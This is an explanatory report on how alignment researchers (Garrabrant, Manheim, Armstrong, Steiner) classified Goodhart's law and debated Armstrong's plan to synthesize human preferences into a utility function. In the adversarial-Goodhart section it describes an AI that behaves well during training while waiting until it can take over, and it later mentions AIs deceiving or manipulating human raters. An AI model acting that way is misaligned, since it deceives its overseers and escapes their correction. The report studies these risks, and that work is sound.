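# Charlie Steiner on the Goodhart taxonomy and Stuart Armstrong's preference synthesis

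## The four types of Goodhart's law, 2017 to 2019

Charlie Steiner, Scott Garrabrant, David Manheim and Stuart Armstrong all write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Steiner is an independent researcher who publishes on the website LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. From 2017 to 2019, Garrabrant and Armstrong were mathematicians, Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Manheim came to alignment from public policy. All four ask how an AI that learns human values could go wrong by optimizing a flawed version of them.

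Value learning means building an AI that infers what humans want and acts on it. Researchers often picture what humans want as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number so that the AI can rank them. The function the AI infers will probably be a proxy, a measure that it optimizes in place of the real goal. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody optimizes it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a narrower claim about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference page on the topic, illustrates the law with the story of a Soviet factory whose managers were graded on the number of shoes produced and made many tiny shoes.

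### Garrabrant's taxonomy

Garrabrant argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (30 December 2017) that Goodhart's law covers at least four separate mechanisms, each with its own remedy. He wrote V for the true goal and U for the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type and the hardest to avoid. Suppose U = V + X, where X is random error. Anyone who selects for a high U selects partly for a high V and partly for a high X. Let V and X be independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and pick an option that scores U = 4. Since V and X enter the sum in the same way, each accounts on average for half of it, so the expected value of V is 2. In general, the expected V is U times the variance of V divided by the variance of U, which here is 1/2. The option was still the right one to pick, since an option at U = 3 has an expected V of only 1.5, but its score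 is too high as a forecast of V. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, another LessWrong post, reports that when every option is really worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three options is overestimated by about 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of thirty by about 2.

Garrabrant's remedy is to use a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. If the standard deviation of X falls to 0.5, the expected V at U = 4 rises from 2 to 3.2. Someone who also wants an unbiased estimate of V can choose with one proxy and then estimate V with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine-learning researchers do this when they hold back some data for testing.

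In extremal Goodhart, the relation between U and V no longer holds at extreme values of U. People observed the correlation in ordinary conditions, but very high values of U may occur only in unusual ones. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play.

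Garrabrant also gives a mathematical version, in which two normal variables U and V are correlated and every point outside a large circle is discarded to represent a limit on what is physically possible. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has radius 10. Among points at U = 6, V averages about 4.8, roughly as the correlation predicts. At U = 9, V cannot exceed 4.4, and at U = 10 the only remaining point has V = 0. Mild selection for U therefore improves V, but extreme selection destroys the gain. Without the circle, only the regressional shortfall would remain. Someone who faces only regressional error should take the highest U available, while someone who faces extremal error should stop short of it. Garrabrant suggests quantilization (choosing at random among the top few per cent of options) and regularization (penalizing extreme or complicated solutions).

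Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy U and the goal V are correlated but U does not cause V. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Practice improves their game but does not make them taller. This type can be recognised because it disappears when one selects cases where U is already high instead of intervening to raise it. Garrabrant recommends selecting where possible, and otherwise working out the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening. He said he could not think of a good AI example.

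Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party whose goal, W, competes with V for the same resources. If that party knows someone is optimizing U, it has reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. For example, hopeful professional basketball players lie about their height. In the AI case that concerned Garrabrant, V is doing what humans want forever, U is doing what humans want during training while the AI is too weak to take over, and W is whatever the AI wants. A system that scores perfectly on U may therefore be waiting until it is strong enough to take over and pursue W.

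He acknowledged that his remedies here are thin. An employer can keep its performance metrics secret from its staff, but he did not expect secrecy to work against a superintelligent adversary. His other suggestion, which he called "not a good plan" but the only one he had, was to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has no room to attach anything to the winning plan. For example, if the only criterion is getting to Mars as fast as possible, a plan that first builds a hostile superintelligence may lose to one that just builds the rocket. But that rocket would probably accelerate too fast for its passengers to survive, which is the extremal problem again.

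### The paper of 2018

Manheim and Garrabrant worked to make the scheme more precise in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They describe a "regulator" who wants to choose among the states of a system by their value on the goal but cannot observe that value, so permits only states that score above some threshold on a metric. (The paper calls the goal G and the metric M, which are V and U here.) This kind of selection is enough to produce the regressional and extremal types.

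They describe two ways extremal failure can happen. In the first, model insufficiency, the proxy is a simplification that fits well enough in the observed range. For example, an analyst fits a straight line or a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are tiny in the data, and optimization then pushes the system to where those terms dominate. In the second, a change in regime, the analyst may have the relationship exactly right for the observed range, but a different relationship holds beyond it. Wind speed, for example, depends on height in one way within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and in another way above it. A richer model can in principle fix the first failure, but analyzing the observed range more carefully won't reveal the second.

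They point out that causal failure can happen without a mistake. A regulator who understands wind perfectly and fills a valley with windmills will slow the wind, undermining the relationship that justified building them. They distinguish three places where the regulator can intervene. The first is a cause that the metric and the goal share, as when a teacher drills general test-taking skill and two exams that used to predict each other do so less well. The second is an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. The third is the metric itself, as when the teacher changes the grades.

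The paper's largest addition concerns several interacting agents, where it splits the adversarial type in two. In adversarial misalignment, the agent has its own goal and acts knowing what the regulator will select for. In the simplest model, the regulator again selects on U = V + X, and the agent selects beforehand for states where its own goal *multiplied by* X is high. If X is centred on zero, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all states. But the regulator then keeps only the states with high U, where X tends to be positive, and among those states the product does correlate with the agent's goal, so the regulator's selection advances that goal. The second type is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Here the regulator deliberately changes the agent's incentives by rewarding high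 U, and the agent finds a way to raise U that the regulator had not considered.

Other agents, on this account, produce no fifth kind of breakdown. They cause or worsen the regressional, extremal and causal ones.

### The goal behind the proxy

Each of these definitions compares U with a fixed goal V. In the regressional case, the error X is U minus V. An extremal failure is a change in how U relates to V, a causal failure is an intervention that changes U without a matching change in V, and an adversary counts as one because its goal W differs from V. In the 2018 paper, V is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, and the regulator's only difficulty is not knowing V fully. This is a fair idealization for a factory owner or a central bank, but it is a much stronger assumption about a person's values as a whole, and Steiner's later rewriting of the taxonomy begins by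 rejecting it.

Armstrong had similar doubts by the spring of 2019. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), he argued that the usual story about Goodhart's law involves an employer and employee who both know roughly what the employer wants but have trouble measuring it. With an AI, he wrote, the goal is hard to *define*. He thought this still left a way to address the problem, because the programmers can tell the AI how unsure they are of their own definition.

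He illustrated this with a robot crossing a grid that contains a baby and other objects, including vases. A robot told only to avoid the baby will crush the vases. Suppose it instead treats the baby as one example of the things people care about, and estimates that people value about one in six of the unknown objects, each at a tenth of the baby's worth. It will then choose a route that crushes only two of them. The robot could also notice that its designers keep revising their estimate upwards, from one in twelve to one in nine to one in six, and raise it to one in three itself.

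Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these discussions, objected that an AI whose understanding of human values never becomes precise might waste most of the universe on things people do not want. Armstrong replied that this waste could be acceptable if it avoided an AI that confidently maximized the wrong thing. He added that he did not assume that humans know their utility function or that observing them over time would converge on a single answer.

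Steiner left a short comment under the same post. He warned that an AI that reasons entirely inside one model of a human may follow that model "off a metaphorical cliff" when it maximizes. He thought that giving the AI more models and choosing the best predictor wouldn't be enough, because the best predictor would be something like a microscopic simulation of the person, in which nothing is picked out as a desire. Prediction would have to be one of several criteria, and he conceded that the others were still ill-defined. The comment drew no reply. The objection is serious because Armstrong's robot could make very cautious assumptions about how many objects people value and still use the wrong kind of model of people.

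Armstrong returned to the subject on 21 October 2019 with *All I know is Goodhart*, which MIRI praised as "nice conceptual progress" in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). He asked what an AI could gain from knowing only that Goodhart's law applies to its proxy. This report follows Garrabrant in using U for the proxy and V for the goal, though Armstrong swapped the letters. If any gap D = V − U is exactly as likely as its opposite −D, the possible gaps average to zero, and the AI does best by maximizing U blindly.

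But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean something stronger, that maximizing U leaves V *lower* than some default policy would. For that to be true, D must fall by more than U rises when the AI switches from the default policy to the maximizing one. This condition breaks the symmetry, because if a gap D meets it, −D cannot. It therefore rules out more than half of the candidate gaps, and those that remain no longer average to zero. The AI now maximizes U plus a correction, which makes its policy less extreme.

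Commenters doubted that the correction would achieve much. One pointed out that an AI warned against a single policy can find another that is just as bad and scores nearly as high on U. Another gave an example in which the goal is x + 2y and the proxy is x. With x at 2 and y at 10, the goal is 22, and raising x to 10 lifts it to 30. But if x and y draw on a shared pool of 20, raising x further to 20 reduces y to zero and the goal to 20, below its starting value. The AI cannot work out that it should stop at 10 just from knowing that Goodhart's law applies, because the stopping point depends on the size of the pool and the value of what the proxy leaves out.

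In this thread, Manheim wrote that Armstrong was, "if I read the post correctly", discussing regressional Goodhart, which occurs whether or not anyone knows the true value function. He also classified another commenter's example, in which an AI estimates a person's sense of beauty by asking questions. Repeated questioning can change the answers, which he classed as at least a causal effect. If the AI chose its questions to exploit the person's biases, he classed the effect as adversarial.

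The regressional label fits the first half of Armstrong's post, where the error is symmetric, better than the second. In Garrabrant's regressional case, a higher U still means a higher expected V, so that mechanism cannot alone leave the maximizer worse off than the default policy. In Armstrong's main example, which looks extremal, a factory maximizes straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails and ends up making far fewer nails. He did not discuss which label fits. The reply that followed addressed the beauty example and said only that knowing a measure can fail in extreme circumstances is "much better than nothing". Nothing in the thread identifies Steiner as a participant.

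The following summer, Manheim gave his view of the missing goal itself in a comment on Kaj Sotala's (2020) *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*. The post relayed a blogger's complaint that nobody can explain what is wrong with a proxy without assuming some true target behind it. Steiner also commented, though he and Manheim did not address each other. Manheim agreed that the true goal often does not clearly exist and may not be coherent, but he did not count such cases as Goodhart's law. He compared them to a small child in a candy store who has one dollar and wants everything. The child will be unhappy later whatever it buys, and no choice of metric would have helped.

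## Armstrong's plan to synthesize preferences and Steiner's replies, 2019

In mid-2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a full statement of what a person wants, which the Goodhart discussions had taken for granted. He numbered it version 0.9 because he expected to revise it. The plan is to construct a utility function, U_H, from the many small and often conflicting preferences that a human H has at a particular moment. Armstrong gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing ideas useful to other approaches. He explained it at length that September in an interview with Lucas Perry, the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

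### From mental models to U_H

Armstrong started from a paper he had co-written, which proved mathematically that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their behaviour without assuming something about how rational they are. For instance, someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and be bad at it, or want to lose and be good at it. The moves are the same either way, and choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which is true.

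Armstrong therefore looked for preferences in the small mental models that people use to think about parts of the world. Within these models, people label some outcomes as better than others, and Armstrong called such a comparison a partial preference. In his example, someone going to the cinema would rather go with a friend than alone. The model contains the film, the person and the friend, and almost nothing else affects it. He also wanted the AI to weight each partial preference by how strongly the person feels about it. He acknowledged that treating these comparisons as a person's preferences is the designers' choice, which he called a normative assumption.

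At any moment a person has only one or two of these models in mind, so the AI has to consider how the person would answer questions. But questions can create new preferences, and an AI that will maximize U_H might ask questions whose answers make U_H easier to maximize. Armstrong limited the procedure to "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that leave the person in a normal state of mind. He also gave less weight to answers about extreme situations, even when the person feels certain.

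The AI must then find out what the parts of a mental model refer to, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong proposed treating this as an empirical question. If a researcher thinks that a pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, the pattern should predict that the person will soon eat. If it predicts sex instead, the researcher has the wrong label. Grounding gets harder when a concept loses its clear meaning in unfamiliar conditions. A preference for "natural" products may make little sense in a world of advanced technology, but people who use the word usually also have in mind "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", and the AI can still apply those concepts there.

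Next the AI sorts the partial preferences into categories. Some are about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, and some are about the person's identity, such as wanting to believe only true things. Others, called meta-preferences, are about the person's other preferences or the synthesis itself. The AI groups similar preferences and extends each group to cover all possible situations. It then puts the results on a common scale where the best possible outcome scores 1 and the average outcome 0, and multiplies each by its weight. By default it adds up the preferences about the world. It combines identity preferences with a formula closer to taking the minimum, because Armstrong thought them more fragile and did not want a large gain on one to make up for the loss of another.

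Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. Armstrong's example was a person who wants to be thin and also wants the cake on the table. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the desire for cake has weight 0.6 and the desire to be thin 0.4, and that an option scores 1 on a desire if it satisfies it and 0 if it frustrates it. Eating the cake scores 0.6 and declining it scores 0.4, so U_H is higher for eating. But the person also wishes to care less about momentary pleasures, and this meta-preference halves the weight on cake even though the person is just as hungry. Eating the cake then scores 0.3 and declining it still scores 0.4, so U_H is higher for declining.

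If the meta-preference had removed only a quarter of the weight on cake, eating would still have won by 0.45 to 0.4. An AI that measured both desires perfectly could therefore still choose wrongly if it mistook a passing remark for a settled wish. A compromise is less sensitive to the size of the adjustment. If a few bites score 0.8 on the desire for cake and 0.7 on the desire to be thin, they beat both alternatives, with a total of 0.76 before the adjustment and 0.52 after it. Armstrong relied on this because he thought that two human preferences are rarely complete opposites and that a weighted sum would lead to the compromise by itself.

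Meta-preferences can also apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a procedure that rewarded simplicity could keep strengthening it. To prevent this, Armstrong ordered the meta-preferences so that each one affects only those below it, and started from a default procedure that they can change only in specified ways. He tried the whole method on a simple agent with contradictory preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. In *Toy model #6* he noted that the agenda had left the use of reason in resolving conflicts to the meta-preferences about synthesis, and thought it might be better to make reasoning an explicit part of the process.

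### Why adequate was enough

Armstrong wanted a utility function because it is stable. He did not claim that people behave as if they had one, and they do not. A person who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie and maple pie for mousse can keep trading in circles, and where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expected that people who could edit their own minds would remove such loops over time, and that which values survived would then depend on accidents. He preferred to construct a stable set deliberately.

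Armstrong wanted the result to stay close to the person's starting values, even if it was untidy. Philosophers often describe an ideal called reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises their values until the values and meta-preferences all agree. Armstrong objected that very simple values reach this state easily, so a search for it may discard most of what the person cared about. He imagined a version of himself who keeps wishing to be more compassionate. This man comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally removes the humans because they damage mountains, with each version of him approving of the next. A drawback of staying close to the starting values is that U_H keeps a person's vices, such as cruelty, although the procedure corrects preferences that depend on factual mistakes.

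No real AI could compute U_H exactly, because it depends on millions of answers to questions that nobody will ask. Armstrong called the version an AI could compute V_H, and argued that it might differ greatly from U_H and still avoid disaster. For example, an AI might consider ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Ordinary people can see that almost nobody wants total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI trying to approximate U_H should see it too. He made a similar argument about the weights. Someone roughly torn between two moral theories might be split 50/50 or 45/55, and a powerful AI would build very different worlds from the two splits. Armstrong reasoned that both worlds should be acceptable if either is, since the person hardly cares which split is correct.

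Under Goodhart's law, V_H is a proxy for U_H, and Armstrong acknowledged a continuing dispute about whether an AI that accounts properly for its uncertainty can safely maximize it. A commenter pointed out another gap in the loneliness argument, which is that the AI's intelligence helps only if the AI is already aiming at U_H and U_H captures what people care about. Armstrong referred the commenter to the rest of the agenda on both points and added that they needed more research. His argument is reasonably strong if the definition is right and the AI follows it imprecisely. It is much weaker if the definition leaves something out, because a more intelligent AI would then follow the faulty definition more accurately.

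### The exchange under the agenda

Steiner commented under the agenda that it was very close to his own thinking, but that Armstrong could go further in considering where U_H is located. In Steiner's view, it exists only in the AI's model of a person. He wrote that people are "clusters of atoms", and that atoms have no preferences until someone describes them at a coarser level, as a person who wants things. That description belongs to a particular model. Once the designers have chosen a model and a procedure for learning values, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Steiner wrote that the task had always been "to model humans as they want to be modeled", a view he called deeply counterintuitive but liberating.

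Armstrong replied in one sentence that this was one of the reasons he spoke of synthesizing or constructing U_H, and not of learning it.

Steiner then saw a public relations problem, because he would have to begin every explanation of his work by telling people that they have no actual preferences and that the AI will try to learn "something adequate". He wondered about inventing technical language in which the AI *does* learn people's "actual preferences" and the phrase means what the public hopes it means, but he was unsure whether this would make clear thinking harder. In the last reply, Armstrong suggested saying that humans have no actual *consistent* preferences, so the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties.

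Armstrong and Steiner agreed on the substance: the designers make U_H, and there is no hidden original to check it against. Armstrong's wording is much easier to accept than Steiner's because it lets people go on believing that they want things. However, the word "approximation" could suggest to a newcomer that an exact answer exists, and Steiner's phrase is harder to misread.

Neither of them asked whether Steiner's remark about atoms also applies to the partial preferences from which U_H is built. Armstrong thought these were firmly located in the person. When Perry asked on the Future of Life Institute podcast whether it was unclear where in the brain's activity a preference could be found, Armstrong disagreed, since researchers can test a proposed match between brain activity and the world. But Steiner's remark applies to a wish for company at the cinema as much as to U_H. The kind of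 test Armstrong described can show that a pattern of brain activity predicts going to the cinema with a friend, but the modeller still has to decide whether to count that pattern as a preference, as Armstrong's own phrase "normative assumption" implies.

### Steiner's separate comments

Steiner explained his doubts in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019). He liked the outline better than most proposals for value learning, but compared its approach to the one the computer scientist Rich Sutton criticized in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that AI researchers make quick progress by building their own knowledge of a subject into a system, but that methods that exploit more computing power win in the long run. In image recognition, Steiner wrote, people spent years designing features by hand, but the models that finally worked were much larger and had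 almost no hand-designed features. Armstrong's categories and levels looked to him like another list of hand-designed parts. He suggested dropping some of the detail so that large models could solve more of the problem themselves.

Steiner compared the problem to designing a dam. Engineers learn how water, steel and concrete behave before they draw the dam, and he thought nobody yet knew much about "the steel and water of value learning". Armstrong had argued for the opposite order because researchers can judge a solution to symbol grounding more easily if they know what they will use it for. He also wanted the whole outline on paper early so that any fatal flaw would show. These are good reasons to sketch a plan, but they don't address Steiner's worry that a better understanding of the basics may call for a different one.

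Steiner's main example of an unknown material was the way an AI describes people. As he had argued under Armstrong's post that spring, an AI that only tries to predict behaviour will drift towards a microscopic description that contains no desires. Human values, he now wrote, appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, "more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics". As a way around this, he considered training an AI on sensory data together with human text, then using words to call up the right concepts. He expected this to fail as the AI's resources grew, because the AI would come to divide up the world differently from people and so apply their words differently to new cases. He allowed that the method might still work in practice.

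Steiner thought the AI needs an "artificial intentional stance". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used "intentional stance" for the way people make sense of one another by assuming beliefs and desires. Steiner stressed that this involves a family of strategies, much more than assuming people are rational. The AI would have to match some of its own ways of understanding the world to the ones it sees humans use. He admitted that nobody could yet say in a principled way what the AI should be matching.

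This affected three parts of Armstrong's plan. Steiner suspected that much of the difficulty lay in eliciting partial preferences, since the AI has to recover the mental model along with the comparison, and may need an artificial intentional stance to do so. He had the same doubt about symbol grounding, where the AI must translate a preference from the person's model into its own terms. Another commenter on the agenda had raised a similar problem. He valued positive conscious experiences but could not say which physical systems have them, and he asked how standard machine learning could extend that preference to every possible universe. Armstrong replied that this was a problem for symbol grounding, and agreed that standard machine learning could not yet solve it. His reply supports Steiner's suspicion, because he was assigning a very hard philosophical question to a step that the agenda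 covers in a few paragraphs.

Steiner was most uneasy about reasoning at the meta-level. People often say things about how to weigh values that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so each extra step of meta-level reasoning made him trust the result less. He thought Armstrong's scheme depends on meta-preferences because the AI never builds one explicit model of the person that would keep the answers consistent. Instead it uses "amnesiac single-shot modules", each of which handles one question and retains no memory. In the cake example, one badly judged meta-preference was enough to reverse the choice. Armstrong's safeguards reduce this danger, because a weak meta-preference cannot overrule a strong desire, but they work only if the AI has measured the strength of both correctly.

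### Would better machine learning be enough?

The longest discussion under Steiner's post was with a commenter who thought he was treating the problem as too special. Generalization, meaning correct performance on cases outside the training examples, is a central concern of all machine learning. The commenter argued that researchers will have to improve it to build a generally intelligent AI, and asked why the improved methods wouldn't handle values too. The commenter added that different brains also encode the world differently, yet a traveller who makes an honest effort can learn the values of a foreign country.

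Steiner answered that the different encodings do matter, because people who agree in everyday life often disagree about unusual moral cases. He gave the example of health. Today, a description of a healthy person and a description of a person whose organs are in good order fit the same people. With better technology, someone who values health might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who values those particular organs would refuse. Steiner also replied that the traveller learns the foreigners' concepts by talking to them and would do far worse with only a snippet of their behaviour, which he thought was all that many value-learning schemes gave the AI.

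He also denied that an algorithm can generalize well on its own. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training, improves image recognition because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and engineers already know that the real boundaries are usually smooth. The data do not determine how to generalize beyond them, so someone has to supply that information. Steiner expected that doing this for human values would take "hard, complicated work".

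The commenter thought the work could be easy. The AI could list every reasonable way to extend what it has learned, find cases where they give different results, and ask people about those cases until few candidates remain. Steiner replied that he did not trust people's answers about what an AI should do with the whole future, and that "generalize well" can mean at least three different things.

- It might predict answers to more questions of the same sort. Most machine learning aimed at this, and here copying people well is success.
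- It might predict people's answers in new kinds of situation. Steiner compared this to training a system to turn the handwritten numbers 0 to 20 into binary and then showing it 33. Every number up to 20 fits into five binary digits but 33 needs six, so the system has to have learned something more flexible than the examples required.
- It might give *better* answers than the people who supplied the data, as when an AI watches humans play Atari games and learns to play above their level. To do this it needs a model of what the humans were trying to do, and in the systems of the time researchers usually wrote that model by hand.

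Value learning must be able to improve on its human teachers, and Steiner argued that getting better at predicting more of the same would not automatically give it that ability. The commenter called the distrust of human answers a new objection, and Steiner agreed. But the commenter argued that careful questioning could still lead from correct copies of human answers to answers people would wish they had thought of. The commenter also asked whether Steiner would trust a computer copy of a benevolent person, reasoning that if no human is fit to decide, humans cannot be trusted to build the AI either.

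Steiner thought that such a copy would probably just keep working on the alignment problem, which was "passing the buck". His stronger objection was that people give poor answers about remote situations, sometimes to protect their self-image, and an AI that asks only about what it finds most uncertain will end up asking the hardest questions and treating the replies as strong evidence. This is a real weakness in the commenter's method, because the cases that separate the last few candidates are likely to be strange ones, where human judgement is least reliable. Armstrong had already allowed for this problem in his agenda by giving less weight to answers about extreme situations. Steiner preferred to have the AI model the human, including the human's errors, and treat preferences as objects within that model.

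One reader asked whether Steiner's approach, which uses larger models and fewer parts that people can understand, might describe someone's preferences in a way that the person could not follow and so would not accept. Steiner did not answer. Armstrong had a related worry that people would reject any U_H simply because a machine had presented it.

None of the twelve comments under the post appears to be Armstrong's, but he responded to the bitter lesson on the Future of Life Institute podcast, whose show notes link to Steiner's post. Perry raised the objection and attributed it to Sutton. Armstrong answered that Sutton's lesson holds where researchers can check the outcome, such as whether a program won a game or labeled an image correctly, but that they have no correct answer to compare with for human values. The AI therefore cannot learn from more data how far to simplify a person's preferences,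 and Armstrong put in constraints by hand to rule out disasters such as oversimplification.

This is close to what Steiner had told the commenter about dropout, that the information needed to go beyond the data has to come from people. By September 2019 both men therefore accepted that designers must build some of their own judgement into the AI. Armstrong put most of his into rules for combining preferences, while Steiner wanted to put his into how the AI models a person. Armstrong nonetheless told Perry that this earlier stage, identifying people's internal models, was the most important part of the project and would depend largely on neuroscience and experiment.

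## Steiner rewrites the taxonomy without true values, 2021 to 2022

In 2021 Steiner set out to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law. While writing, he became convinced that the usual way of stating the law was leading him to "talk complete nonsense", so he wrote five posts about that problem instead. The title of the sequence, *Reducing Goodhart*, refers to both of his aims, which were to make Goodhart failures rarer and to explain how they arise from physical facts about people. He thoroughly rewrote the sequence in 2022, so some comments under the posts respond to an earlier version.

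Steiner objected to V, the fixed goal in Garrabrant's taxonomy. In the taxonomy, whatever an AI learns about human values is only a complicated proxy for V, so any value-learning AI that doesn't find V exactly seems bound to fail. Steiner called this view Absolute Goodhart and V the "True Values". He thought the view led researchers to look for something that does not exist.

### One person, many models

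Steiner developed a point about atoms and preferences that he had made to Armstrong in 2019. Anyone who infers a person's values has to decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the answers to new situations. The physical facts do not determine these choices. Two observers may agree on everything a reluctant addict has said and done, yet one may describe the addict as wanting heroin and the other as not wanting it. Steiner concluded that several reasonable models fit a person, each with different preferences, and that none of these is the unique V.

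A commenter on the introduction proposed a smaller fix, in which people have one coherent set of preferences for each environment they might live in and another set about which environment they would like to be in. An AI would check where someone was before choosing their food. Steiner replied that this scheme builds a large utility function out of small local ones, and that at some point the AI must infer the local ones directly from behaviour. He did not think people act like rational maximizers at any level, so the original problem would remain for the local functions. In another reply, he said that people have values in the ordinary sense of the word, but no single utility function "any deviation from which is bad".

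Another commenter, writing under the fourth post, thought the talk of models was unnecessary. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several, the commenter saw only a preference against killing in conflict with a preference for saving lives. Steiner accepted the rephrasing, but he had in mind something like ten thousand overlapping descriptions, most of them as passive as different descriptions of a thermostat. He did not want readers to imagine a couple of dozen inner agents bargaining with each other.

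### Competent preferences

If many models fit, an AI needs some way to decide which preferences to take seriously. Steiner first tried competent preferences, which are those that are very useful for predicting what a person does. His example was trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash they brought out of a pool. The dolphins hoarded trash and tore it up to deliver more pieces. People who hear the story assume that the trainers wanted a clean pool, because this predicts the trainers' behaviour much better than assuming they wanted a pool full of scraps. Steiner compared such preferences to the ideal gas law, which describes gases well within a limited range but isn't fundamental.

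He suggested measuring competence as the bits a model saves in predicting a person, minus the bits needed to state the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing someone as preferring two bananas to one takes 10 bits and saves 40 bits in predicting their choices over a year. The model scores 30. A version with a long list of exceptions might save 45 bits but take 25 to state, so it would score 20.

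The score alone is not enough because, as Steiner had said in 2019, the best predictor of a person might contain no preferences. He therefore considered only "agent-shaped" models, which describe the person as pursuing goals, and admitted that he could not yet define this properly. The models also need to include human limitations, because people don't prefer cancer just because nobody takes the physically possible series of actions that would cure it.

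When a commenter asked what it would mean to violate a competent preference, Steiner answered that the preference goes unsatisfied. Someone who has only ever received one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how they have reacted to getting one. The same reasoning explains the problem with an AI that learns only to predict when people will press a "like" button, which may come to treat any press as good, including one it obtained by deceiving people. An AI that models people as fallible agents can at least represent the difference between a good outcome and a favourable rating.

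However, an AI cannot avoid trouble just by checking its plans against people's competent preferences. A person can competently want bacon and competently want to stay slim, so every possible future violates some of these preferences. The check works when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, as with the dolphin trainers, and Steiner called these preferences one-sided. The check also fails where people cannot judge what the AI has produced. Steiner imagined an AI that learns from human ratings, is patched to stop it manipulating the raters, and then recommends a very strange event. People have no competent preference against the event, but they may still distrust the process behind it. Steiner described this distrust as a meta-preference about how an AI should interpret people. Competence is also a poor guide to importance, since someone may be very predictable about trivial purchases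 but unsure how to act on a value they hold dear.

### The four types translated

Steiner's replacement, Relative Goodhart, keeps the structure of Garrabrant's arguments but uses one model of a person's values in place of the "proxy" and other models in place of "True Values", especially the models people find obvious when they reason in words. Goodhart's law then means that making the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values often makes it bad according to others. Steiner credited Armstrong with a similar formulation, that Goodhart's law is "model splintering for values".

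Steiner worked from Garrabrant's post and discussed it in his own posts. Nothing in the comment threads identifies Garrabrant or Manheim as a participant. The translations below are a reconstruction that applies Steiner's rule to each type, with illustrations added. Steiner's own remarks are attributed to him by name.

In the regressional type, an option's score on one model has a part that other models share and a part specific to that model. Picking the highest score selects for both. If the two parts vary equally and independently, an option that scores 4 on the chosen model will score about 2 on the others, as Garrabrant's V averaged 2 when U was 4. Steiner added what he called variance-seeking pressure, which pushes the search towards options where the chosen model can differ most from the rest.

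An exchange under his third post shows why this addition matters. In the post, Steiner described an AI that fits a curve to human ratings of actions and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. He wrote that it would "predictably mess up" because of the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate whichever option looks best. A commenter objected that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the action with the highest estimate is still the right one to pick. Mateusz later made the same point about noise that is simply added to the target, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*.

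Steiner agreed and explained that curve fitting alone makes the uncertainty unequal, because candidate curves agree near the data but can diverge far from it. Correcting for the curse therefore keeps the AI close to its training data, and the commenter accepted this.

To see the difference, suppose the options' real values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is also normal. The best estimate of an option's value is then its score divided by 1 plus the variance of the noise.

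| Option | Score | Noise variance | Corrected estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Close to the data | 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Far from the data | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

The raw scores favour the distant option, but correcting them puts the nearby option ahead. If both had a noise variance of 0.25, the estimates would be 1.6 and 2.4 and the order would not change. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general result that when options differ enough in reliability, the one that appears best can predictably be the wrong choice. Steiner's rewritten post keeps the sentence that the commenter criticised almost word for word.

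Unequal uncertainty also connects the regressional type to the extremal one. In the extremal type, an AI that pushes one model's score very high will probably produce a world unlike the one people used to build the models. Small differences between the models can then become very large. For example, Steiner's healthy cyborgs from 2019 would score well on a model that values health and badly on one that values human organs. Steiner saw both types as simplifications of the same mathematics. The regressional version assumes a well-behaved noise term, which allows a more specific prediction.

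The causal type arises when two modelled preferences usually go together and the AI acts on one without affecting the other. Steiner noted a related problem with models at different levels of detail. "I like dancing" belongs to a coarse-grained model that divides a day into activities such as dancing or taking the bus, while "I like tasting sugar" belongs to a fine-grained model of momentary sensations. An AI can sometimes change things in the fine-grained model without changing the coarse-grained one, for instance by giving someone the sensations of dancing while they sit at home all evening.

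In the adversarial type, another agent finds out which model the AI is optimizing and makes the outcomes that agent wants score well on it. A seller who knows that an AI judges taste from clicks can design products that attract clicks, even if a model based on what customers say they want would score those products low. Comparing several models makes this harder, but an adversary that knows every model can try to score well on all of them, so the translation probably helps least with this type.

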